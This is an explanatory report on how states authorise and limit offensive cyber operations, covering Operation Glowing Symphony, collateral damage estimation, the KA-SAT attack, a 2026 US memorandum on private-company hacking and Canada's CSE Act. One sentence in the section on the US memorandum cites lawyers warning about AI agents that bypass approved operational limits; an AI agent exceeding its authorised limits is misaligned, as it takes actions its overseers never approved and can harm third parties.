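| September 12, 2016 | Concept of operations | Planners set objectives and measures of success, most of them [redacted] |
| October 7, 2016 | Progress review | Coalition agencies would help act against targets; the target priorities are [redacted] |
| November 4, 2016 | Notification plan | Contacts for Israel and the Netherlands; nearly everything else is [redacted] |
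| November 7, 2016 | Mission checklist | Regular reports every six hours, with exceptions for disagreements, changes to the mission and calls to stop |
| November 8, 2016 | Authorization | Strategic Command, then Cyber Command's parent organization, authorizes the operation; no start date appears |
| November 9, 2016 | Operation order | Cyber Command turns the concept into an order and assigns tasks |
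| July 1, 2017 | Extension | The operation is still running |

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* gives the most detailed account of the approval, though the public scan is poor and some gaps may be copying faults rather than redactions. A targeting board validated ISIS as a military target. Each offensive mission also needed a "strike package" containing an assessment of its intelligence and technical gains and losses, a political-military assessment, a legal review, and a concept of operations. Planners also had to deconflict targets under an agreement among the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies.

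Planners needed the political-military assessments for operations against the adversary's infrastructure, but agencies struggled to finish them on time. U.S. Cyber Command wanted to streamline the assessments because it expected to run more operations "throughout the global Internet infrastructure".

At the end of the review, [redacted] departments or agencies did not agree to the operation. Their main concerns are redacted. Senior leaders tried to settle the disagreements, and the head of Cyber Command took those that remained to the defense secretary. The Deputies Committee and Principals Committee then met several times and changed the concept of operations. The secretary cleared the revised operation, and the first approved window for strikes lasted 30 days.

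Here, the PPD-20 system changed the plan. U.S. Cyber Command gives a mixed account of how the objections affected the operation. In one passage, it reported that officials resolved them in a way that respected other agencies' interests and still achieved the desired effect. In another, it complained that the time needed for negotiations had prevented it from [redacted] "as originally designed". Both could be true if the delay spoiled only part of the plan. Because the objections are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

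### Telling other countries

Both sides had reasonable arguments in the dispute over whether to warn countries that hosted ISIS servers. A warning respects the host country's sovereignty, and that country's police might be able to remove the material themselves. But a warning can leak, and the host government might object or act too early, giving ISIS time to move.

The November 4 notification plan presumably set out who would be told what, and when. The contacts suggest that Israel and the Netherlands had some role, but that role is redacted, and being listed as a contact does not show that either country hosted a targeted server.

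The 30-day assessment only hints at how the dispute ended. U.S. Cyber Command called closely coordinated notification, when required, "paramount to operational success." It also identified [redacted] as an "unresolved policy issue" and wanted the policy to allow it to [redacted]. That issue may have been notification, but it could just as easily have been another question about operating in foreign networks.

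Planners had apparently estimated that the operation would cause no collateral effects, but it still needed [redacted]. This is consistent with officials worrying less about damage than about where operators would go and whom they would upset. A target list cannot settle that concern unless it also includes each target's location and the host country's position.

### Did operators stay within the list?

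U.S. Cyber Command reported that in Operation Glowing Symphony, which it called its most complex offensive operation up to then, the coalition had acted against "only those target elements approved for action". This is encouraging, if true, given the operation's complexity. But the command was judging its own work, and acting only against approved targets does not rule out passing through other systems to reach them.

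Other records make the process look less orderly. In after-action slides, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) judged the procedures for operational deconfliction "too immature" to carry out. The slides are hard to read in places, but some proposed targets apparently did not go through the full interagency check. Staff recommended creating an approved target list and distributing it after deconfliction. Operators clearly had lists already, so the problem was probably that offices did not share a single authoritative version.

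The same thing happened with the mission checklist. On November 9, the operations center updated it to version 14, but the copy available to participants at 1 p.m. was still version 13. Nobody has publicly linked this mistake to any harm. But a clear limit doesn't help if the operator has an old copy, and the Sanremo message format is meant to prevent that.

Staff also considered what to do with "aim points of opportunity", specific points of attack discovered during an operation. Cyber Command's teams proposed passing them to allies, who would take action themselves. C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020) noted that the military usually holds such information closely. In the slides, Cyber Command asked whether an ally's deconfliction would be good enough and how it would protect other US agencies' interests. It recommended a formal agreement with allied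 partners.

The proposal could save time if the ally already had permission to act, but it could also let a force get around its own limits by finding a partner with looser ones. Coalition members often have different ROE, and Cole and colleagues recommend a table showing what each country's forces may do. The table helps a commander choose the right unit for a task, but it would not by itself stop someone from handing a partner a target that US officials had refused to approve.

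By its 120-day assessment, the command was asking for broader changes. C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020) reports that without "significant policy changes" from the defense secretary's office, the command was "limited in its ability to challenge ISIS [redacted]". The command had good reason to want faster approval for targets it found during an operation. But the changes would also have given it more freedom to act, and the agencies that objected have not published their side.

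### What the lawyers do

Legal advisers take part before and during an operation but do not command it. Cole and colleagues want the legal adviser to be one of the operations staff's main assistants in drafting ROE. The adviser works out the mission's legal basis and whether an armed conflict exists, and checks that the rules are lawful and reflect national policy. In a 2023 speech, the U.S. Department of Defense's general counsel said that lawyers can also show policymakers "the full menu of legally available policy options".

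A lawyer may have to tell a commander that an attractive option is lawful but outside the mandate. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) write in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* that US military lawyers spend enormous amounts of time on where an operation's authority comes from, because every activity needs an express source of command authority.

U.S. Cyber Command's *Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a heavily redacted briefing, gives its legal opinion in one sentence: "There is no legal objection to the proposed COAs". COAs are courses of action, the alternative plans that staff present to a commander. The courses of action are redacted, and so is any reasoning behind the opinion. A fuller legal review probably existed, since every strike package required one.

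### Fewer lawyers in a larger war

Bobenrieth and Watts, who both teach at US Army institutions, think this support will be much thinner in a war against a major power. An enemy can detect the electronic signals from a large headquarters and destroy it with long-range weapons, so armies will spread their command posts out. Communications will often fail, so commanders will have to delegate decisions, including those about cyber operations, to lower units. Those units will have fewer lawyers, most of them generalists.

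They give the example of a November 2017 exercise in which a military lawyer less than a year out of law school was the only attorney advising a corps-level operations center. For three weeks she advised on every kind of warfare, including cyber operations, because her senior colleagues were busy elsewhere.

One exercise cannot show what a real war would be like, and the shift has not clearly happened yet. Bobenrieth and Watts acknowledge that public Army doctrine does not clearly give brigades, which have about 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, independent authority to conduct cyber operations. Specialists can also need months to prepare access to an important foreign network, which a brigade can't easily do in the middle of a battle. Delegation seems more likely for jamming or hacking nearby military equipment than for entering a distant power company's network.

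Still, their argument does not require every brigade to have its own hackers. If a central team prepares the access and a local commander chooses when to use it, the local lawyer may still have to advise on the effects. The Standing Rules of Engagement already include a procedure for requesting additional authority that military lawyers know how to use. Giving local commanders the power to approve an operation may therefore be easier than giving their units the expertise.

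Bobenrieth and Watts want clearer written guidance to make up for the missing specialists. The Defense Department's law of war manual has more than 1,200 pages, but its chapter on cyber operations has 15, and the department has not changed that chapter substantively since 2015. The gaps are greatest for operations below the legal threshold of an attack, which Bobenrieth and Watts believe make up a significant share of wartime cyber operations. Army doctrine also uses "attack" more broadly than the law does, so a generalist lawyer could easily apply the wrong rules.

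Better guidance would help with that kind of mistake and with routine questions, such as who may approve a particular effect, but it would help less when the facts are missing. Even with an excellent manual, a young lawyer cannot tell a commander whether an unfamiliar server belongs to the enemy if the only analysts who know are at a headquarters that has lost its connection.

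## How is harm beyond the target estimated?

Before a strike, military planners estimate the harm it may do to people and property other than the target. For bombs and shells, the US military has a standard method based on distance from the explosion. For cyber operations, the public guidance lists questions but gives no comparable method, because damage spreads through network connections that planners may not know about. Researchers have proposed methods that rely heavily on expert judgment. Every estimate assumes a particular target, tool and intrusion path, so part of it becomes invalid when an operator takes another route.

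### How planners estimate the damage from a bomb

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction to all US commands, analysts work through up to five levels. They can usually stop at the first level where the risk is low.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot near a school. At level 1, analysts confirm that the depot is a lawful target and draw a line around it that would contain the effects of almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal. The school is inside the line, so they go on to level 2, where they consider one class of weapon, such as precision-guided bombs, and measure from the exact aim point. At level 3 they choose a particular warhead and fuze. At level 4 they look at how nearby buildings are built, and they may require the bomb to arrive from a certain direction and explode underground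 or inside the depot. Each level reduces the risk to the school and further limits how the pilot can attack.

If the school is still within range, analysts move to level 5, where they estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by its population density and a casualty factor. For example, if a bomb affects 2,000 square meters of a market with one person per 100 square meters, 20 people are exposed. With a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is five casualties.

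The distances come from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models. At levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open beyond the set distance should have less than a 10 percent chance of a serious or fatal wound from fragments or debris. At level 4, the limit is less than 1 percent structural damage to neighboring buildings.

The more harm a strike is expected to cause, the more senior the official who must approve it. Under the 2015 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, a strike was rated "5-High" if its casualty estimate exceeded a cutoff in the rules of engagement. The president or the defense secretary had to approve such strikes, according to a 2009 briefing by the Joint Staff's lawyers, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*. The Pentagon dropped the cutoff from its doctrine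 in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the outlet that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces officials to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. The Defense Department considers its process rigorous without such a number.

The five levels are still in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a five-day course on them, which schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands also teach. The course is based on a 2024 edition of the instruction that only people with government access can read. None of the lessons is about cyber operations.

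### Why a network has no blast radius

A bomb's fragments slow and its blast weakens with distance, so a building far enough away is safe. Engineers can also test a bomb in the desert and learn a good deal about what it will do elsewhere. Romanosky and Goldman (2016) argue in *What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* that physical damage is relatively easy to assess, partly because such weapon characteristics are well understood and partly because definitions are settled and legal and policy frameworks are reasonably clear.

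Malware does not weaken with distance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged in 2015 that a thousand miles may matter less than the number of links or nodes between one system and the next, or how similar their code is. Links matter when one system needs another to work, as when a shop cannot take payments because its bank's server is down. Similar code matters when the same malware or command works on every machine of a certain type, even if those machines do not depend on each other.

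A planner needs to know what each system depends on, because the number of links between a system and the target does not show how far harm will spread. A machine one link away may be unaffected because it has a backup, while an ambulance dispatch system ten links away may fail because its staff log in through the target. A system's owner may be the only person who knows its dependencies, and sometimes even the owner discovers them only when something breaks.

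In its 2018 doctrine, the U.S. Department of Defense warns planners about "cascading" effects, which can spread from the target to systems that depend on it, to similar systems or to larger ones. It also warns about "compounding" effects, which arise when several effects interact. For example, a hospital may be able to manage without its phones or without its pagers, but losing both at once could leave a doctor unreachable.

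### Five questions for planners

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that there was no joint method for estimating collateral damage from cyber operations and similar capabilities. They told regional and other major commands to work with Cyber Command to develop a repeatable one. Until it was ready, planners were to ask the same five basic questions they would ask about a bomb, with some changes. These questions are hard to answer for a target like the rented server that an ISIS editor shares with a hundred other customers.

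Planners start by asking whether they have positively identified the target, since an estimate for the wrong server is useless. They can identify it by its network or web address, and should also find the equipment's physical location if feasible. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that, in recent experience, most collateral damage had come from misidentifying the target.

Planners then ask which civilians or civilian systems are within the weapon's range. For the rented server, these would include the other customers and anyone who depends on them. Third, planners ask whether a different weapon or method would reduce the harm. Operators might change the code so that it deletes only one customer's files, or act at night when fewer people use the server.

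Next, planners estimate civilian casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that an operation without explosives can still kill people. But for most cyber operations the estimate will be zero or close to it, and it does not measure harm such as a hundred businesses losing their records. Finally, planners ask whether the harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether a more senior commander should decide.

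The 2015 instruction partly addresses those lost records, because it counts effects as damage even if they occur entirely within cyberspace. A year later, Goldman and Romanosky wrote that legal and policy frameworks did not squarely address unintended harm to data, "or at least they do not do so publicly". They were right to add that qualification, because the Joint Chiefs had marked the instruction as not approved for public release. But classifying lost data as damage does not establish how much weight planners should give it.

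### What researchers have proposed

*A methodology for cyber operations targeting and control of collateral damage* (Fanelli and Conti, 2012) rejects the conventional view that limiting a cyber operation to particular places and groups is extremely difficult or impossible. The paper came out of U.S. Cyber Command, which had an interest in showing that its weapons could be precise, but Stuxnet is evidence for the paper's position. It spread to computers in many countries, but its makers designed it to damage only equipment set up like that of an Iranian enrichment plant.

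Stuxnet also shows the limits of this kind of control. Its makers controlled where it did physical damage much better than where it spread, and the owners of infected computers still had to clean them. Careful design also requires detailed knowledge of the target.

Fanelli and Conti were mainly concerned with controlling harm, while Romanosky and Goldman (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage*, consider what to count as harm. They argue that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage, and they propose ways for both the military and law enforcement to estimate it. Including law enforcement is sensible because when detectives hack a criminal's server, innocent people may be using it too. On this approach, a planner would list the data that an operation might delete, alter or expose, and then identify who relies on it. Deleting a copy of a public price list might do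 almost no harm, while changing one digit in a patient's dose could be worse than taking the hospital's website offline.

In doctoral research at Delft University of Technology, Maathuis (2020) and her colleagues built a model to support targeting decisions. Governments keep most cyber operations secret, so the researchers had little data. They therefore analyzed both real operations and realistic invented ones, and interviewed experts. The model first estimates and classifies an operation's effects, then assesses whether the harm is proportionate.

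It uses fuzzy logic, a technique for reasoning with categories that have no sharp boundary. Instead of labeling an eight-hour outage either "moderate" or "serious", an analyst might say that it fits "moderate" to degree 0.6 and "serious" to degree 0.4. A rule might then state that if an outage is serious and the system is essential, the harm is high. If the system fits "essential" to degree 0.9, a common way to apply the rule is to take the smaller number, so that "high harm" gets a strength of 0.4. The software combines many such rules into one result. (These numbers only illustrate the technique.)

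Fuzzy logic suits this problem because experts think in words like "serious", and because it requires them to write down their rules, which others can then challenge. But the output can look more precise than it is. If the experts have never seen a regional payment system fail, their rules will not capture what happens when one does. Agreement with experts would also be weaker evidence for the model than accurate predictions of damage from real operations, but secrecy makes such predictions difficult to test.

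Larsson's (2025) systematic review, *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations*, found several frameworks and methods that apply to estimating harm beyond the target. But Maathuis (2026) criticizes existing approaches for often treating proportionality as a threshold to check once, when whether an operation is proportionate can change as it proceeds.

### A worked example

Suppose planners want to shut down a server that an enemy unit uses to organize supplies, for 12 hours. They know of three civilian systems that depend on it. For each one, they estimate the probability that the shutdown will disrupt it and score the severity of a disruption from 0 (nobody notices) to 100 (many deaths). They multiply the two to get the expected harm for each system, then add the results. A colonel may approve an operation with a total of up to 10, and anything higher goes to a general. All the numbers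 are invented.

| Dependent system | Probability | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight company's booking site | 0.60 | 5 | 3 |
| Town's tax portal | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
| Clinic's appointment system | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| **Total before the operation** | | | **7** |
| Ambulance dispatch, discovered during the operation | 0.30 | 80 | 24 |
| **New total** | | | **31** |

The colonel approves the operation with an estimated harm total of 7. Once inside the network, the team discovers that ambulance dispatchers log in through the same server. A 30 percent chance of disrupting the dispatchers raises the total to 31, three times what the colonel may approve.

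Even if 30 percent is too pessimistic, the colonel had only 3 points to spare. To stay within the limit, the chance of disrupting ambulance dispatch would have to be 3.75 percent or less (3 divided by 80). The team could hardly be that confident about a connection it had just discovered.

Adding the scores assumes that two failures together do no more harm than the same failures separately, a weakness that a real review would need to address. If the clinic and the dispatchers went offline at once, patients could neither reach the clinic nor get an ambulance. If there is a 4 percent chance of both failing, and the combination does an extra 50 points of harm, the total rises by another 2 points.

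Averages also hide rare disasters. The tax portal and the clinic contribute the same 2 points, although a failure at the clinic would be four times as serious. Officials could add a rule that any possible harm above 50 must be referred to the general, however unlikely it is. The rule would apply as soon as the team found ambulance dispatch, with no need to argue over the probability.

The larger problem is that the first total counted unknown systems as zero. Planners could add a reserve for them. If one operation in four turned up a missed dependency, and each added 12 points on average, the reserve would be 3, bringing the original total to exactly 10. Cyber Command might be able to calculate this reserve from its own records, but there is no public data on how often its estimates have been wrong.

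### The attack on KA-SAT

On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Western governments blame Russia. According to The Record, US and European officials believe the aim was to weaken Ukrainian government and military communications.

The hackers got in through a misconfigured VPN device, used for remote access, and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. According to Telecoms Tech News, they then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of home modems at the same time. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, leaving the modems unable to connect.

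Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of the customers it counted were outside the country at war. If the figures were, say, 5,000 and 30,000, six in seven affected customers would have been outside Ukraine.

The German company Enercon lost the ability to monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines remotely. Enercon told The Stack that the turbines were in "central Europe", though many accounts, including The Record's and CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, place all of them in Germany. The number is therefore better supported than the claim that all the turbines were in Germany. Enercon was describing the loss of a remote connection, which is different from the turbines stopping. The loss still mattered because it lasted several weeks, according to CCDCOE.

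Physical distance would have been a poor guide to this harm. A wind farm in northern Germany is hundreds of miles from Ukraine, but its modem could receive the same command as one in Kyiv. The hackers could reach all the modems from one place, so the damage did not have to spread from one to the next. Viasat says the incident stayed within a single consumer section of the network, so there was a technical boundary, though it did not match any national border.

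A planner using the method in the worked example could have estimated the probabilities fairly well, since nearly every modem that received the command was likely to fail. Severity would have been much harder to estimate, because a customer list might show that an energy company had a modem, but not that the company used it to control a turbine, or how long a replacement would take.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers made such an estimate. They may have overlooked the turbines, or known about them and not cared. Because they had reached the management system, they may have been able to send the commands to fewer modems, but the public evidence does not settle this. SentinelOne, a security company, called the turbine outage "spillover", which reasonably describes the result but does not establish what the attackers intended.

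### When the operator changes the path

A completed review gives a commander an estimate for a known target, tool and path, based on what planners knew that day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates for physical weapons "perishable". Before a strike, commands should normally use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing seems to have changed. Estimates for cyber operations can go out of date faster, because a cloud company can move a customer's server in minutes, while a school is likely to be in the same place after three months.

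The estimates also assume that the weapon works as designed and that nobody changes how it reaches the target. The Joint Chiefs specifically exclude "altered delivery tactics based on operator judgment". In a cyber operation, choosing another intrusion path is such a change, and operators, whether people or AI agents, do it routinely when a password stops working or a server goes offline.

Some of the estimate is still useful after such a change.

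| Finding | Does it survive a change of path? |
|---|---|
| The target's identity and military use | Yes, until the target's use changes |
| Harm from losing the target | Mostly, if the effect, timing and duration stay the same |
| How the tool behaves on the target | Only if it arrives with the same access and finds the same conditions |
| Whether operators can reverse the effect | Perhaps, but the new path may not give them a way back in |
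| Harm to machines along the way | No, because planners examined different machines |
| Which owners and countries are affected | No, except for those connected with the target itself |
| Whether the total is below the approval threshold | No, someone has to calculate it again |

In the worked example, assume the original path ran through a server the team had rented for itself, so it added nothing to the expected harm. That server goes offline, and the only other route runs through a pharmacy chain's ordering system. The team thinks there is a 10 percent chance of crashing it, with a severity of 50 because some patients would not get their medicine. This adds 5 points. Even without the ambulance dispatchers, the total is now 12, so the colonel can no longer approve the operation, although the target, the tool and the intended effect are unchanged.

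Pilots sometimes face a similar problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognized in 2009 that enemy defenses might prevent a pilot from approaching in the direction that the estimate required. The choices were to drop the restriction, replan the strike with a different weapon, achieve the effect another way, or abort, depending on command policy, the rules of engagement and the sensitivity of the target. A cyber team that loses its planned path has much the same choices.

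## How precise are the mandates that states have published?

Published laws and directives on offensive cyber operations are fairly precise about who may act and who must approve. They set broad limits on targets and effects, and some include an expiry date. They contain much less on methods, and almost nothing on the route an operator takes to the target. The main recent US text is an August 2026 memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf. Canada, Britain and Japan have each tried a different way to constrain operators.

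These texts are public rules that determine what officials must put in the mandate for a single operation. That mandate is usually secret and may be much more precise than the rules above it. The public rules can be compared on six points: who may act, against whom, with what effect, by what method, for how long, and when they must stop.

### Private companies under federal control

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which President Trump signed on August 12, allows vetted American companies to break into the systems of foreign criminal groups. Two executive directors oversee the program, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A company needs a contract with one of these departments and works under its control. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational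 Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), stresses that the program is not "hack back", in which a victim retaliates on its own.

Companies can also propose operations. A bank that has lost money to a ransomware gang could give its evidence to a participating company under a commercial agreement. The company could then draft a plan for the directors, in which case the firm that hopes to carry out the operation would write the first version of the mandate.

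The legal basis is less certain than the chain of command. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that no court has squarely decided whether this exemption covers a private company working for an agency. The drafting adds to the uncertainty, because the clause that gives the directors their power to approve refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments". This presumably includes contractors' employees, since the program would otherwise make no sense, but the White House could easily have made that explicit.

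The program covers cyber effects operations and cyber surveillance operations, and defines them much as PPD-20 defines effects operations and collection. Surveillance can include "manipulation or temporary disruption" that the collection requires, provided nobody intends physical effects or an impact on the system's usability. A company's scan would therefore still count as surveillance if it accidentally crashed a shipping firm's server. Both kinds of operation need written approval, so a company could not avoid review by labeling an effects operation as surveillance.

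### Which groups count as criminals?

A company may target foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or US interests. The White House excludes groups that are formally part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" on its orders, and tells officials to assume that a group is neither unless "clear intelligence" establishes otherwise.

The word "wholly" and the presumption both widen the set of targets, as a few cases show.

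| What officials know about the group | Does it qualify as a target? |
|---|---|
| It commits fraud for money and has no known state ties | Yes |
| Clear intelligence shows that a government sometimes gives it tasks and protection | Yes, because the government does not wholly direct it |
| Some reports suggest that a government runs it, but the intelligence is unclear | Yes, because of the presumption |
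| Clear intelligence shows that a government wholly directs it | No |

The second case may be common. Gary Corn, Cyber Command's former top lawyer, told Cybersecurity Dive that many proxies do not work wholly under a government's direction, and that governments use them when they want to. The outlet cites Evil Corp, a gang with close ties to the Russian government, which has occasionally supported it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the memorandum expressly forbids operations against state-associated groups. That overstates the exclusion, which does not cover groups with looser ties.

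The practical argument for the presumption is that it lets officials reach a decision when the evidence is unclear. CSIS notes that working out a group's ties to a state can take months, by which time the opportunity to act may have passed. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* that Russia is an especially hard case. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even show that the administration wants to disrupt state proxies whose links are hard to prove.

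The rule is easy to apply, but it can give the wrong answer because it treats every doubtful group as an ordinary gang. A foreign government that finds an American company inside one of its units will not be much reassured that US officials had presumed the unit was a gang. Under international law, Corn said, the United States is accountable for what the company does, even if the company broke the program's rules.

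The other half of the definition is vaguer still, because the White House does not define "cyber-enabled crime". At a panel summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), someone asked whether companies could watch foreign groups that try to influence US politics. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, could not rule it out, though he hoped other laws would forbid it. CSIS adds that the administration counts Mexican drug cartels as transnational criminal organizations, and some companies may not want to provoke them. CSIS recommends that the government give companies a list of permitted targets, along with the intelligence behind it. A list would be more precise, because officials would decide each group's status once, before anyone drafted an operation against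 it.

### The bar on "Critical Outcomes"

The directors may not approve an operation that results in a "Critical Outcome". An action meets this definition if it is *likely* to cause loss of life or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that it is unclear whether someone more senior could approve such an operation or whether it is prohibited entirely.

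This clause is narrower than PPD-20's test of "significant consequences", which also covered serious harm to foreign policy. An operation that disabled an ally's hosting company for a week could do great diplomatic damage without being likely to hurt anyone, and this clause would not stop the directors from approving it.

The text sets no probability for "likely." In the worked example in the previous section, planners found a 30 percent chance of disrupting ambulance dispatch. The chance of a death would be lower, so on an ordinary reading a death would not be "likely" and the bar would not apply. A cautious official might still refuse, but the text would not require it.

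The part about the use of force depends on how officials interpret that disputed term. If they count only injury or physical damage, they could approve erasing a criminal bank's records, but perhaps not if they also count serious economic harm. The White House could have avoided the dispute by listing prohibited effects, such as any interruption to a hospital or a power grid.

### What must a written approval contain?

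The directors must review every "cyber operations package" and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. This is stricter than approving a whole campaign only if each package is small. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the White House does not define a package, and they take it to mean a proposal that identifies targets and procedures. A package could describe one server or a gang's entire network.

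The memorandum also sets no time limit on an operation, though it requires the government to reassess each company at least once a year. The directors can put an end date in a package, and perhaps always will, but the public text does not require one.

The published mandate also leaves methods largely open. The law firm Snell & Wilmer says the precise scope of permitted surveillance will depend on the program's procedures and on the approval for each operation. The White House names kinds of systems that operations may involve, including industrial controls, but it does not ban any technique, such as malware that spreads by itself, or require a package to list the machines on the way to the target. The procedures must include standard templates for identifying targets, and a classified annex governs how officials make sure that operations hit only criminal groups. The templates or the annex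 might cover the intrusion path.

Companies have a strong reason to want detailed mandates. Bailey told the panel that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions and use no discretion. Cooper and Chertoff reach a similar conclusion about lawsuits, based on a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor. Under that decision, contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. Cooper and Chertoff warn that a company whose AI agents bypassed the approved limits could face significant liability.

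This is awkward for the company because its operators have to choose their steps as they go. If the package prescribes each step, it protects the company only until something unexpected happens. Authorizing "all necessary steps" gives the company room to work, but a court might find that nobody specifically authorized the step that caused the harm. A sensible lawyer would probably ask for explicitly stated broad categories of permitted action and someone to call about anything else.

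### When a company has to stop

The clearest stop condition applies when a company discovers activity "exceeding the parameters and restrictions" of the approved operation. The program's procedures must then require the company to stop, carry out "minimization procedures" and immediately notify the National Coordination Center, the federal body that manages the program. The center passes the notice to the Justice Department. In US surveillance law, minimization means limiting what the government keeps and shares about Americans. The White House does not explain what minimization would involve after a company has deleted someone's files.

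The three examples of excess are targeting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system that a US person controls. These are only examples, so breaking into an unapproved server in France should trigger the same duty if the package limited the company to other countries. If the package set no limit on countries or routes, the break-in would not count as excess.

Jason Kikta of the software company Automox told the panel that these protections guard against targeting Americans by accident but not on purpose. That is a fair reading of the duty to stop, but a separate clause covers deliberate targeting. It requires only that officials first obtain "any necessary authorization", from a judge or otherwise.

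The memorandum also imposes a weaker duty in a situation that may be more dangerous. If a company comes to reasonably believe that an operation *may* have a Critical Outcome, the procedures must require it to notify the center immediately, but the memorandum does not require it to stop. In the ambulance case, a 30 percent risk to dispatchers could well justify a report. The procedures or the package would determine whether the company should continue while it waits for an answer. The drafters may have had a good reason for the difference, since abandoning an operation halfway can leave a system in a worse state than finishing it, but they could still have required the company to pause where it safely can.

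Both duties depend on the company noticing something. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits for "non-compliance" with its contract. Wiley's lawyers note that nobody has defined that term. If reporting a mistake could cost the company its bond, it has a reason not to look closely for mistakes. The contracts could fix this by protecting companies that report promptly.

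### Did the government issue the procedures?

The White House gave the directors until October 11, 60 days, to establish operating procedures. Whether they met the deadline has not been publicly confirmed. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not decided how to pay or protect companies. If it was still filling leadership posts, some of the people responsible for the procedures may not have been in place by the deadline.

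The directors may have issued them privately, because the White House did not require publication. The program cannot lawfully start under its own terms until they exist, since the directors may approve only operations that comply with them. A progress report to the White House, which may also stay secret, is due 180 days after the signing, in February 2027.

### Supporters and critics

The administration's argument rests on the scale of the crime. American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The White House blames outdated frameworks, poor coordination and a lack of consequences for criminals. Kyle Hanslovan, who runs the security company Huntress, told Cybersecurity Dive that old forms of cooperation could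 not deal with AI-powered threats and that his company was eager to help.

Other supporters attach conditions. Jason Healey said he would have hated the idea ten or fifteen years ago, but that the chance to put defense first had passed. He wants specific criteria for telling whether the program works or makes things worse. CSIS suggests a limited pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would help with the weakness of the text, because a wallet is a much better defined target than a gang, and seizing it is less likely to break anyone else's computer.

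Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, called the program "a bad idea". He considers hacking an essentially governmental function and thinks the administration has misunderstood how connected the internet is. An American company that wants to reach a Russian gang will have to go through systems in many other countries, and any of those countries may object. This is the strongest criticism of the text as a mandate, because its definitions cover the gang, but much of the diplomatic risk comes from going through the other countries' systems.

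Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told The Record (*Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals*, 2026) that the oversight procedures were unclear and that the administration should have worked with Congress. Bailey (2026) would partly agree, having stressed that a memorandum cannot override a statute. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey also doubts that executives at companies large enough to make a difference will accept such poorly defined risks.

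Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology raised a problem that better drafting might not solve. Private companies are supposed to add speed, but the government must check that an operation won't ruin, for example, a Justice Department investigation that is close to an indictment. These checks take up the time that the companies were meant to save. Officials could reduce the delay by clearing a list of targets in advance, but they would have to check again whenever a company found a new machine.

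### Canada: classes of activity

Canada has put more of its system into statute. The Communications Security Establishment Act, in force since 2019, governs the country's signals intelligence agency (CSE). CSE may conduct "active" operations to disrupt or influence foreign people, states and groups in matters of international affairs, defense or security, and "defensive" operations to protect federal systems and other systems that the government has designated as important.

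Canada's defense minister can authorize the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) to conduct active and defensive cyber operations for up to a year. Active operations also need the foreign minister's request or consent, while for defensive ones the defense minister only has to consult the foreign minister. The defense minister must conclude that the activities are reasonable and proportionate, and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective in another way. The CSE Act forbids the agency to direct its activities at Canadians, or to direct these operations at infrastructure in Canada. In these operations, CSE also may not cause death or bodily harm, intentionally or through criminal negligence.

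The act allows a wide range of methods. An authorization can let CSE gain access to foreign systems, install or delete things on them, and do anything else reasonably necessary to support those activities. It must state which "activities or classes of activities" the minister permits, so its precision depends on how broad a class can be. A class such as "interfering with a terrorist group's communications" could cover blocking one account or shutting down a telephone network.

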